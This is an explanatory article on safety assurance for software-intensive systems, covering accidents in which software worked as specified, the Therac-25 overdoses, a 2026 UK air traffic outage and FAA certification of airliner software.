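# Automation-induced accidents and the safety assurance of software-intensive systems

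## How a system can be unsafe when nothing in it fails

A software-intensive system is one whose behaviour depends largely on software interacting with hardware, other software and people. Examples include airliners, radiotherapy machines, space rockets and modern cars. Software has contributed to accidents in all of these, often while working as its designers intended. Safety assurance uses evidence and argument to justify confidence that such a system is safe enough to use. Most of its methods were developed for machines made of valves, relays and wires, where accidents usually began with a broken part, and they are less useful when no part breaks.

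### Safety and reliability

An accident is an unplanned event that causes an unacceptable loss, such as death, injury or the destruction of property. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident under some conditions in its environment. For example, a car whose steering moves without a command is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on the traffic, the road and the driver's skill. The car's designers can't control those things, so they try to remove or control the hazard by writing safety requirements, which state what the system must or must not do. These requirements can conflict. For example, the doors of an automatic train must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency.

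In engineering, a component fails only when it stops doing what its specification requires. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, since nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. Leveson begins her case against traditional safety engineering by distinguishing the two, which are easily confused.

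Her example of reliability without safety is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as legs of that kind were expected to do. The software engineers had learned that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut down the descent engines, and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Her example of safety without reliability is fail-safe design, in which a system goes into a safe state when it breaks. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring fails may needlessly delay trains every week without endangering anyone.

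Making a system more reliable can make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether its requirements are right for its real use. The difference matters in every accident of this type. The Mars lander's software could have passed any amount of verification and still been unsafe.

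### The reactor that followed its instructions

The standard teaching case comes from a chemical plant in England. Trevor Kletz, a British process safety specialist, and Leveson both used it, and *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) presents a small formal model of it. A computer ran a batch reactor by working two valves, one that let catalyst into the reactor and one that let cooling water into the condenser. If anything in the plant became abnormal, the computer was to leave every controlled variable as it stood and sound an alarm.

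On one occasion the computer had added catalyst to the reactor and had just started to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held everything steady, including the cooling water, which was still flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and released the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

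The water and catalyst valves stayed where the computer had set them. The oil sensor sent its signal, the relief valve opened under pressure as designed, and the computer followed its rule exactly. The gearbox's low oil was arguably a fault, but the gearbox played no part in the overheating, and any other alarm at that moment would also have frozen the water valve. Leveson concludes that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

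The rule was reasonable for most states of the plant, in which holding the valves still keeps the process steady and gives the operators time to investigate. It is dangerous only in the short interval between adding catalyst and reaching full cooling, when conditions in the reactor change even if the valves don't move. Whoever wrote the rule had apparently not considered an alarm in that interval. It is easy to state in hindsight the safety requirement that was missing, which is that cooling water must follow once catalyst is added.

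Chen and Motet's model shows where that requirement matters. In it, *c* stands for opening the catalyst flow, *w* for opening the water flow, *l* for the low-oil signal, *a* for the alarm and *e* for the end of operations. A normal run is *cwcwcw* and so on. The original design is an automaton (a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them) that accepts *l* after either *w* or *c*. Accepting it after *w* is harmless, but accepting it after *c* permits the run *cwclae*, in which no water follows the last dose of catalyst. The repair adds a second automaton that governs the steps of the first and allows *c* only if *w* comes next. Running the two together removes only the step from *c* to *l* and leaves every safe run intact.

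The model, however, simplifies the plant. It treats opening the water valve as instantaneous, but the real computer had already begun to raise the flow when the alarm came. A requirement that said only "open the water after the catalyst" could have been met that day while the reactor still overheated, so a useful requirement would have to specify a flow rate. The repaired controller also ignores the oil signal between opening the catalyst valve and opening the water valve. That seems right for a gearbox alarm, but it would be a poor rule for an alarm about the water pump. Even with two valves and one alarm, getting the requirement right takes knowledge of chemistry and plumbing that isn't in the code.

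Leveson lists three ways that correct software can be unsafe in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*. The specified behaviour may itself be unsafe, as in the reactor. The requirements may omit something that safety needs. For example, a computer on an F-16 fighter raised the landing gear at a test pilot's command while the aircraft was on the runway, because nobody had required it to check for weight on the wheels. Finally, the software may do something beyond what its requirements describe. Leveson holds that almost all software-related accidents in the two decades before the paper trace back to flawed requirements. She argues from cases and gives no count, so "almost all" is best read as an expert's judgement.

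### Complexity and coupling

The best-known explanation of why competent engineers miss such combinations came from a sociologist writing about a nuclear power station. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a relief valve that had stuck open. Pressure fell in the core but rose in the pressuriser, a connected vessel that the operators had learned never to let fill up. They cut back the emergency injection of water that the core needed, and the core was seriously damaged. An indicator in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that a signal to close had been sent.

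In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Charles Perrow argued that nobody could have prevented the accident. He called such accidents "normal" in some systems, meaning that the character of the system makes them bound to happen sooner or later. His later work settled on two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned and unfamiliar interactions among parts, producing sequences of events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes the state of many others. The pressuriser at Three Mile Island shows how complexity delays diagnosis, since two readings that normally agreed had diverged. The plant's steam generators show how tight coupling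 shortens the time available for diagnosis, since they could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in the rival designs that Perrow cites.

Perrow used "system accident" to describe several small failures combining in ways that no one expected. Leveson and her colleagues broadened the term to cover any accident that arises from interactions among components, even if none of them failed. The reactor accident in England fits this broader definition but probably doesn't fit Perrow's original one.

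Software tends to make a design's interactions more complex and its coupling tighter. When rods, cables and gears connect the parts of a machine, their bulk and cost limit how many connections engineers will add. Code has no such limit. Leveson calls the result the "curse of flexibility", because a tangled program is as easy to write as a clean one, perhaps easier, and no physical sign shows when it has become too complex for its designers to understand. Functions that look separate then turn out to interact. She cites an official notice to airlines about a stall warning that could come late if the aircraft approached a stall while its flaps were moving, although each component worked to its specification. Software also tightens coupling because engineers use computers to let one controller manage many interacting parts at once.

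Testing cannot rule out unsafe behaviour in these systems, because they can have too many states to check. Leveson's group modelled the logic of an airborne collision-avoidance system and found roughly 10^40 possible states. At a billion states a second, testing them all would take more than 10^23 years.

### Had anyone seen it coming?

The historical record gives reason to doubt Perrow's claim that these accidents are unforeseeable. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) cite research to support the view that people could have avoided many accidents by heeding warnings. Their table of past accidents lists exactly the same events as those at Three Mile Island happening earlier at plants in Ohio and Switzerland. For Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant whose gas leak killed thousands in 1984, it lists an earlier leak and an investigative journalist's warning.

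Perrow's own article contains much of the evidence. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described the mechanism of the accident in a report that reached the nuclear regulator in November 1977 and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, in April 1978. The manufacturer took nine months to reply that it had considered these matters, and the accident happened two months later. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a stuck relief valve and cut back the injection, as the operators in Pennsylvania later did. They avoided a similar accident because the plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer who investigated urged the company to warn its other customers. His memo circulated for months, and the matter ended with an ambiguous remark by the water cooler. The same type of valve had failed at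 least eleven times before.

Perrow knew all this, but argued that warnings always outnumber accidents and that people can identify the important ones only afterwards. American utilities were sending some 2,000 event reports a year to the regulator, which had no workable way to analyse them. He also noted that after the accident Babcock and Wilcox sent out a new instruction to keep the injection running. Within months it proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions went back to something close to the old ones.

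The reply explains why a busy organisation might pass over a warning, but it does much less to justify the word "unforeseeable". Michelson worked out the sequence from the design, without hindsight. The plant's owners and regulator lacked a way to get such an analysis to the people who needed it, and Perrow partly concedes this when he observes that a loosely connected industry "muffles warnings". *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) accordingly challenged the theory on its central example and offered an alternative to technological inevitability as an explanation of major accidents.

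Dulac and colleagues dispute, on engineering grounds, Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. They say he considered only one way of making a system safer, which is redundancy through backups and safety devices. He was right that these add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a design, or fit an interlock that blocks a dangerous sequence. They also don't need to predict every cause of an accident to protect against it. For example, ships carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed all the ways they might sink.

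Other scholars had cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as proof that organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reject that argument too. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. This supports Perrow's view that tight coupling makes complex systems prone to accidents, but undercuts his conclusion that those accidents are inevitable.

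High complexity and tight coupling make accidents harder to prevent. Designers will overlook some dangerous combinations, operators will struggle to understand them in time, and the relevant warning will sit among hundreds of others. That is a good reason to reduce both properties. Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually reach the same basic goals, but they admit that complicated ones often offer more functions and greater efficiency, so simplifying means giving some of that up. Despite these difficulties, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, found sustained falls in accident and death rates in some industries, but also that growing complexity now threatens to outpace the methods that produced those falls.

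### Eight places where things can go wrong

Attributing an accident to "the requirements" is still vague. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) breaks the engineering of critical systems into eight simplified steps, with an autopilot as the main example.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people and other systems involved.
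2. They write system requirements, which state what effect the system should have on that environment and leave open how. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, the autopilot must keep the aircraft within a certain range of heights.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
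4. They write safety requirements. These constrain the system requirements, set acceptable failure rates and call for layers of defence, for example that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
5. They validate the requirements, checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own, as a fire-suppression system does when it fails, so the work goes round until nothing new appears.
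6. They specify how the system will work. Anyone who notices a new hazard at this stage refers it back to the systems engineers.
7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements, by review, analysis and testing, or with a monitor that checks the system while it runs.
8. They assemble an assurance case, the overall argument that the work done in the other steps is enough, on which someone decides whether the system may enter service.

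The first five of the eight steps all concern the world outside the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents of modern aircraft to the fifth step and none to the seventh. They regard hazard analysis, validation and the final argument as the hardest steps. Leveson's preferred tool, a diagram of who controls what from the regulator down to the machine, addresses much of the same material.

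The English reactor's builders completed the seventh step correctly, since the program matched its specification. The trouble began at the third step, where the hazard analysis, if there was one, missed the possibility of an alarm between adding the catalyst and cooling the reactor. The fourth step produced no safety requirement for that case, and validation at the fifth did not expose the gap. For the Mars lander, the first mistake came earlier, in the description of the environment, which gave the programmers a signal that meant "landed" but omitted that unfolding legs could also produce it.

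## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

Unlike the reactor and Mars lander programs, which did what their specifications required, the software in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, had coding errors. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They call the case "fairly unique" for involving coding errors at all. But those errors only partly explain the overdoses, since an older machine contained one of them and hurt nobody.

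### Two treatments from one beam

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold eleven Therac-25s, five to American hospitals and six to Canadian ones. The machine was a linear accelerator, which drives electrons into a narrow, high-energy beam. Doctors treat tumours near the skin with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, and the Therac-25 could deliver both.

In electron mode, the machine produced a weak beam of 5 to 25 million electronvolts, and magnets spread it over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, it fired electrons at 25 million electronvolts into a metal target, which gave off X-rays. A cone called a flattener then evened these out. So little of the energy got through the target and flattener that the electron current had to be about a hundred times greater than in electron mode.

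A turntable carried the equipment for each mode and rotated the right set into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the machine was never supposed to fire in that position. If the X-ray current came on while the turntable was in any position other than the X-ray one, the beam reached the patient without passing through the target and flattener.

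AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. For the Therac-25, the company left them out and relied on software to check the turntable. Hospitals heard that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was "virtually impossible", according to the Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative*.

### Five patients, five separate problems

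A normal single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half of those who receive it.

The first known overdose took place in June 1985 in Marietta, Georgia. A woman receiving electron treatment after breast surgery felt intense heat and told the operator she had been burned. The hospital's physicist later estimated she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers replied that it could not. The patient lost her breast and the use of her arm.

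In July, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed a message that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after such a pause, and the machine stopped again. After the fifth pause it shut down completely. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but blamed a microswitch that reported the turntable's position. It changed the switches and the software that read them, and told customers that the machine was now much safer.

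In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red burn on her hip. AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the burn and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The company already knew about the Hamilton overdose, and the patient in Georgia had sued it. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. In a report quoted in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, its physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out an overdose because the manufacturer had added safety devices. The microswitch modification had therefore made this overdose harder to recognise.

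In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's back with an electron beam. She typed "X" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, changed it to "E" and turned the beam on. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the console indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed. The man, who had felt something like an electric shock, was trying to get up when the beam hit him again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could neither see nor hear him. Later estimates put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads over about a square centimetre. He died five months after the accident.

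AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. They told the hospital that they knew of no other accidents and suggested that the man had received an electric shock. An outside engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. In April the same operator made the same correction while treating a man for skin cancer on his face. "Malfunction 54" appeared again, and he died within three weeks.

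The machine's messages and AECL's assurances made the overdoses hard to recognize. The radiation overwhelmed the dose detectors, which gave low readings, so the console indicated an underdose. American rules at the time also relied heavily on manufacturers to report problems, according to BTW Media, and AECL was certain that overdoses could not happen. As a result, when a hospital asked whether others had seen the same problem, AECL said that none had.

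### The correction within eight seconds

Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, took the machine out of service. He and the operator, who remembered what she had typed, repeated the sequence until they could produce "Malfunction 54" at will. The error depended on typing speed, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it on their own machine until Hager told them to type faster. The operator had entered so many prescriptions that she could correct one in seconds. AECL had made this easier at operators' request by letting them copy settings with the return key instead of retyping them.

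The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the exact order or timing of events. Several tasks in the program took turns on one processor and shared variables in memory, with no reliable way of preventing one task from changing a value that another was still using. The overdose then developed as follows:

1. The operator typed "X", filled in the remaining fields and brought the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program treated its arrival there as a sign that data entry was complete.
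2. The data-entry routine looked up the X-ray settings, including the high current, and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator moved the cursor back up, changed "X" to "E" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds had passed.
4. A different task read the new value and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The magnet routine was supposed to check for edits while it worked. A flag switched that check on, but the program cleared the flag after setting the first magnet instead of the last, so the routine missed the correction and the X-ray settings stayed in place.
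6. The screen showed a correct electron prescription, and the operator turned on the beam.

A slower operator would have finished the correction after the magnets were set, and the program would have handled it properly. The operator's speed, a skill that hospitals want, therefore contributed to the hazard.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the fault. His department used a Therac-20, which blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week when a new class of students arrived, and then hardly at all for months. Borger found that the students were editing prescriptions in unusual ways and that certain sequences blew the fuses. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but its hardware circuits monitored the beam independently of the computer. They prevented the beam from turning on in the wrong configuration, so the error blew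 a fuse and caused a delay.

AECL had reused software from its earlier machines in the Therac-25, and those machines' years of use without injury seemed to be good evidence that the code was safe. Borger's discovery undermines that evidence. The Therac-20 had been safe partly because its hardware protected patients from software errors, and nobody had traced the blown fuses to the program. The old safety record did not apply to the Therac-25 because AECL had removed that hardware.

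### The counter that rolled over

In January 1987, while AECL and the American regulator were still negotiating repairs, a sixth patient received an overdose at the same hospital in Yakima. A different error caused this overdose. The operator put the turntable in the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then pressed a button marked "set", which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position before treatment.

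While the machine waited for that button, a setup routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable stored in a single byte. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. A byte can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable went from 255 back to 0.

The operator pressed "set" when the variable was at zero. The program skipped the check, and the beam came on at full X-ray strength with the mirror in its path. The console showed a dose of 7 rads, but AECL later estimated that the patient had received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April. If operators pressed the button at random times, roughly one press in 256 would have coincided with the zero, so the fault could go unnoticed through months of ordinary use but was almost certain to occur eventually. The repair was to set the variable to a fixed value instead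 of adding to it.

### Two numbers without evidence

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* explains that such an analysis starts from a hazard, such as too high a dose per pulse, and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. It ends at basic events with known probabilities, such as a resistor breaking. Multiplying and adding those probabilities gives a probability for the hazard.

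The method works for resistors because engineers have tested thousands of them. For the software, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as electrical noise. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure. Both software faults were of the kind the analysis excluded, so the figures would not have applied to the Tyler accidents even if they had been right for electrical noise.

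The testing was also limited. AECL's quality assurance manager testified that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company used a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software events, which it justified by the software's past performance. It conceded in its final report that many results depended on the rate chosen for software. A single rate for every kind of software error is hard to defend, because an error that misspells a message and one that misplaces the turntable are unlikely to be equally common.

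AECL gave its second figure after the Hamilton accident, when it modified the microswitches and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. It could not have known this, because it had not reproduced the accident, admitted that it only suspected the microswitch, and had no measured hazard rates from before and after the change to compare. The calculation may have been reasonable for failures of the turntable switch, but it was worthless as an estimate of the risk to patients, four more of whom received overdoses after the change.

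### What the regulator required

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let AECL sell the Therac-25 as equivalent to machines already on the market, which spared the machine more rigorous review. After the Tyler accidents, AECL first wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the key that moved the cursor up and cover the switch beneath with tape. The FDA found the letter inadequate because it did not explain the defect or how dangerous it was. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and required AECL to notify its customers properly and submit a plan of correction.

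AECL revised the plan five times over about a year, as the FDA pressed for documentation and test plans that the company had trouble supplying. One programmer had written most of the code over several years and left little explanation of it. After the second Yakima accident, the American and Canadian authorities recommended that hospitals stop routine use of the machine until AECL repaired it.

The changes that AECL announced in February 1987 did more than correct the two software errors. They included a hardware circuit that measured the radiation and cut off the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The changes also included a device that measured the turntable's position separately from the microswitches. Under the final plan, the machine also suspended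 treatment where it had previously paused and invited the operator to continue.

The single-pulse circuit was probably the most valuable of these. It would have limited the dose in both Tyler and Yakima, even if no one had identified the software errors. Correcting the Tyler error did not fix the one in Yakima, and the program might have contained a third. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that designers still often replaced hardware safety devices with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

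### One millisecond in September 2026

Race conditions still get through modern testing, and one caused a failure in British air traffic control on 8 September 2026. The National Airspace System, the central flight data system of the air traffic company NATS, keeps flight plans and assigns the codes that identify aircraft on radar. Shortly after 10:00, it was processing a manual request for a code when a more urgent message arrived. It paused the request to handle the message, as it normally would, but a defect in old software made it resume incorrectly and write corrupted data. Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* reports that the message had to arrive within a window of about one millisecond to trigger the defect, while the request was partway through updating a value.

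The outage caused disruption but no injuries. The control centre for high-level traffic over England and Wales lost some of its live flight data when its link to the system dropped. NATS (2026) says the link is designed to do this to keep a serious error from spreading. Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to them by radio. They handed flights over to neighbouring centres manually, and because this took more work, NATS cut the number of aircraft in the airspace. It handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the expected 8,000 or so. Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* cites an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre that cancellations and delays of more than two hours affected 450,000 passengers. NATS itself says that safety was maintained throughout, and nothing published so far contradicts it. It also says that the fault was unrelated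 to its 2023 outage.

ABC News' *UK air traffic controller blames a millisecond-software glitch for flight cancellations* (2026) reports that Britain's transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, asked why nobody had found the defect before it "caused chaos". One reason is that ordinary tests vary a program's inputs, and NATS found nothing abnormal in the request or the flight plan attached to it. A tester could have entered the same request and message thousands of times and seen a correct result each time. AECL's engineers likewise saw correct results when they entered Hager's keystrokes, until they typed fast enough.

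To find such a fault deliberately, testers must control the timing as well as the inputs. They can interrupt a task at each point where it changes shared data and check whether it resumes correctly. Reviewers can also search the code for data that one task may alter while another is using it, and programmers can then make each update indivisible. This work is slow in a large old system, which soon presents too many possible interruptions to test them all. The defect in the flight data system was present throughout its years of trouble-free service, so such a record is weak evidence that the work is unnecessary.

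The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates NATS, is now conducting an independent review. According to Reuters' *UK to probe air traffic control glitch that grounded thousands of flights* (2026), the review will examine NATS's account of the causes, its plans to replace its critical systems, and how well it carried out earlier recommendations. The regulator is due to give the transport secretary an initial report by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March.

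## How airliner software is certified

Before a new airliner may carry passengers in the United States, its maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets a long list of rules. Certification is the FAA's formal finding that it does, although the agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. The FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it never certifies software separately, because a program is safe or dangerous only as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft.

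One such function is automatic pitch trim. An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabiliser, whose angle helps hold the nose up or down. The angle needed changes as the aircraft burns fuel and changes speed, so a computer controls an electric motor that adjusts the stabiliser. If the motor runs when it shouldn't, the nose may pitch up or down too strongly for the pilots to correct.

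### Sorting failures by their effects

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing in each phase of flight. They do this before anyone has decided how to build the functions, so the answers don't depend on whether software or a cable will perform them.

The governing rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's guidance on meeting it, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts the effects of failures into five classes. The pitch-trim examples in the table are illustrations, and a real assessment might grade them differently.

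| Class | Effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Pitch-trim example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | The maintenance log omits a trim entry |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | Automatic trim stops with a warning, and the pilots trim by hand |
| Major | Much more work, or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Trim stops without warning during an approach |
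| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or a few people badly hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million | Trim runs the wrong way and the pilots barely stop it |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Trim runs to its limit and nothing stops it |

The last two examples differ in whether the pilots intervene in time. The FAA does not think anyone can yet assign a probability to pilot error. Its guidance lets the analyst assume that the crew will respond correctly if the signs of trouble are recognisable and the workload is bearable. That assumption can raise the permitted failure rate a hundredfold, and a similar one contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*, the NASA engineer Mallory Graydon (2023) notes that a failure's effects and class are often determined by expert judgement,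 and that a simulator can check only some of the crew's reactions.

The same software can also fall into different classes depending on what it is used for. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, assessed an experimental system that recognises which lamps are connected to an aircraft's computers. If it recognised none of them, they found no safety effect for the cabin lighting, since the emergency lights would still work, but they classed the same fault as hazardous for the emergency lighting.

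### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition dates from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, severe accidents were then happening about once in every million flight hours, and the regulator estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that a new design should have no more than one severe accident caused by its systems in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check this proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which came to one in a billion hours.

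Nobody had counted the hundred conditions. The FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion figure in 1982 and has kept it because safety in service has been acceptable. The agency says that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that a calculated probability below it is not enough if experience shows the condition can happen. The regulation itself gives no number. It requires a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of that type.

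The verbal definition and the numerical limit are fairly consistent for a single condition. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would accumulate 75 million hours, so a condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7 per cent chance of occurring in that time. But if a hundred conditions were all at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight catastrophes on average. The method therefore relies on there being fewer such conditions, or on most of them being much rarer than the limit.

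Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, so a bolt whose loss would bring down the aircraft is unacceptable even if it breaks only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree simply won't happen, but it doesn't let applicants use probabilities to argue for the exception.

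### A fault tree for runaway trim

Because one failure may not cause a catastrophe, the trim motor needs a second line of defence. Suppose that a separate monitor watches the stabiliser and opens a cut-off switch if it moves when it shouldn't. A fault tree, the kind of analysis AECL used for the Therac-25, starts from "trim runs to its limit and nothing stops it" and works back to four component failures, with invented round numbers:

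- The trim computer's hardware fails and sends a false command, 8 times in a million hours.
- A relay sticks and keeps the motor running, 2 times in a million hours.
- The monitor stops working, 2 times in a million hours.
- The cut-off switch jams, once in a million hours.

The runaway starts if either the computer or the relay fails. Because both failures are rare, their rates add, so runaways start at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

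The protection is lost if either the monitor or the switch fails, and the failure stays hidden, or latent, until a test reveals it. If the system tests itself after every ten hours of flying, the chance that the protection has already been lost is at most (2 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶) × 10 = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

A catastrophe occurs only if there is a runaway while the protection has failed. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the rate is 10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, about a third of the permitted rate. With a test every 300 hours, the same parts would give 9 × 10⁻⁹, nine times the permitted rate.

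The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect that September, tightened the requirements for latent failures. In it, the agency acknowledged that its regulations had not prevented it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that needed only one more to cause a catastrophe. Designers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA also limits the chance that the hidden failure is present to one in a thousand. Assuming that failure is present, the remaining ones must occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours.

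The trim system meets both limits, at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵. The version with a test every 300 hours would also meet them, but it would miss the one-in-a-billion target, which still applies. The new limits exclude a different design, in which a very reliable part makes up for a backup that is often broken. If the part fails once in a hundred million hours and the backup is broken one time in twenty, the probability of losing both is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That meets the one-in-a-billion target, but on one flight in twenty a single failure after takeoff would be enough to cause a disaster. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria for latent failures in 2010, and Europe's regulator adopted them in January 2020.

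### The assumption of independence

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if faults in the computer and the monitor are independent. Suppose one computer fault in a thousand comes from a power surge that also disables the monitor. Those faults alone would cause catastrophes at 8 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, more than 25 times the rate from all the other combinations. To stay within the limit, fewer than about one computer fault in 11,000 could have such a shared cause. The result is far more sensitive to the independence assumption than to modest errors in the failure rates.

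The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Applicants use three kinds of study to look for hidden connections between failures. A zonal analysis examines equipment that sits close together. A particular risk analysis traces the effects of outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or flying engine debris. A common mode analysis looks for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance.

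These studies depend heavily on past accidents. Graydon cites United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, when debris from one engine disabled three redundant hydraulic systems. Engineers now check for this kind of damage and for less visible shared weaknesses, such as an error in a software library that two computers use. Graydon warns that analysts may still miss what they don't know to look for.

### From severity to assurance level

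The fault tree gives failure rates for the computer's hardware but none for its program. Manufacturers have records of how often relays wear out, but a program doesn't wear out. Given the same inputs, timing and internal state, it does the same thing every time. An error in the program is present in every copy from the start and appears whenever the right circumstances arise, as it did when the operator in Tyler typed quickly. The program's failure rate would depend on how often those circumstances occur, and engineers who knew the circumstances would correct the error.

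AECL assigned figures to its computer anyway and left programming errors out of them. A manufacturer also cannot measure the failure rate directly, because no feasible amount of testing would establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors, which are mistakes in the requirements, design or implementation that may cause failures. Developers of simple systems can find errors by testing exhaustively. For complex systems, where that is impossible, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors until there is adequate confidence that the system meets its safety objectives.

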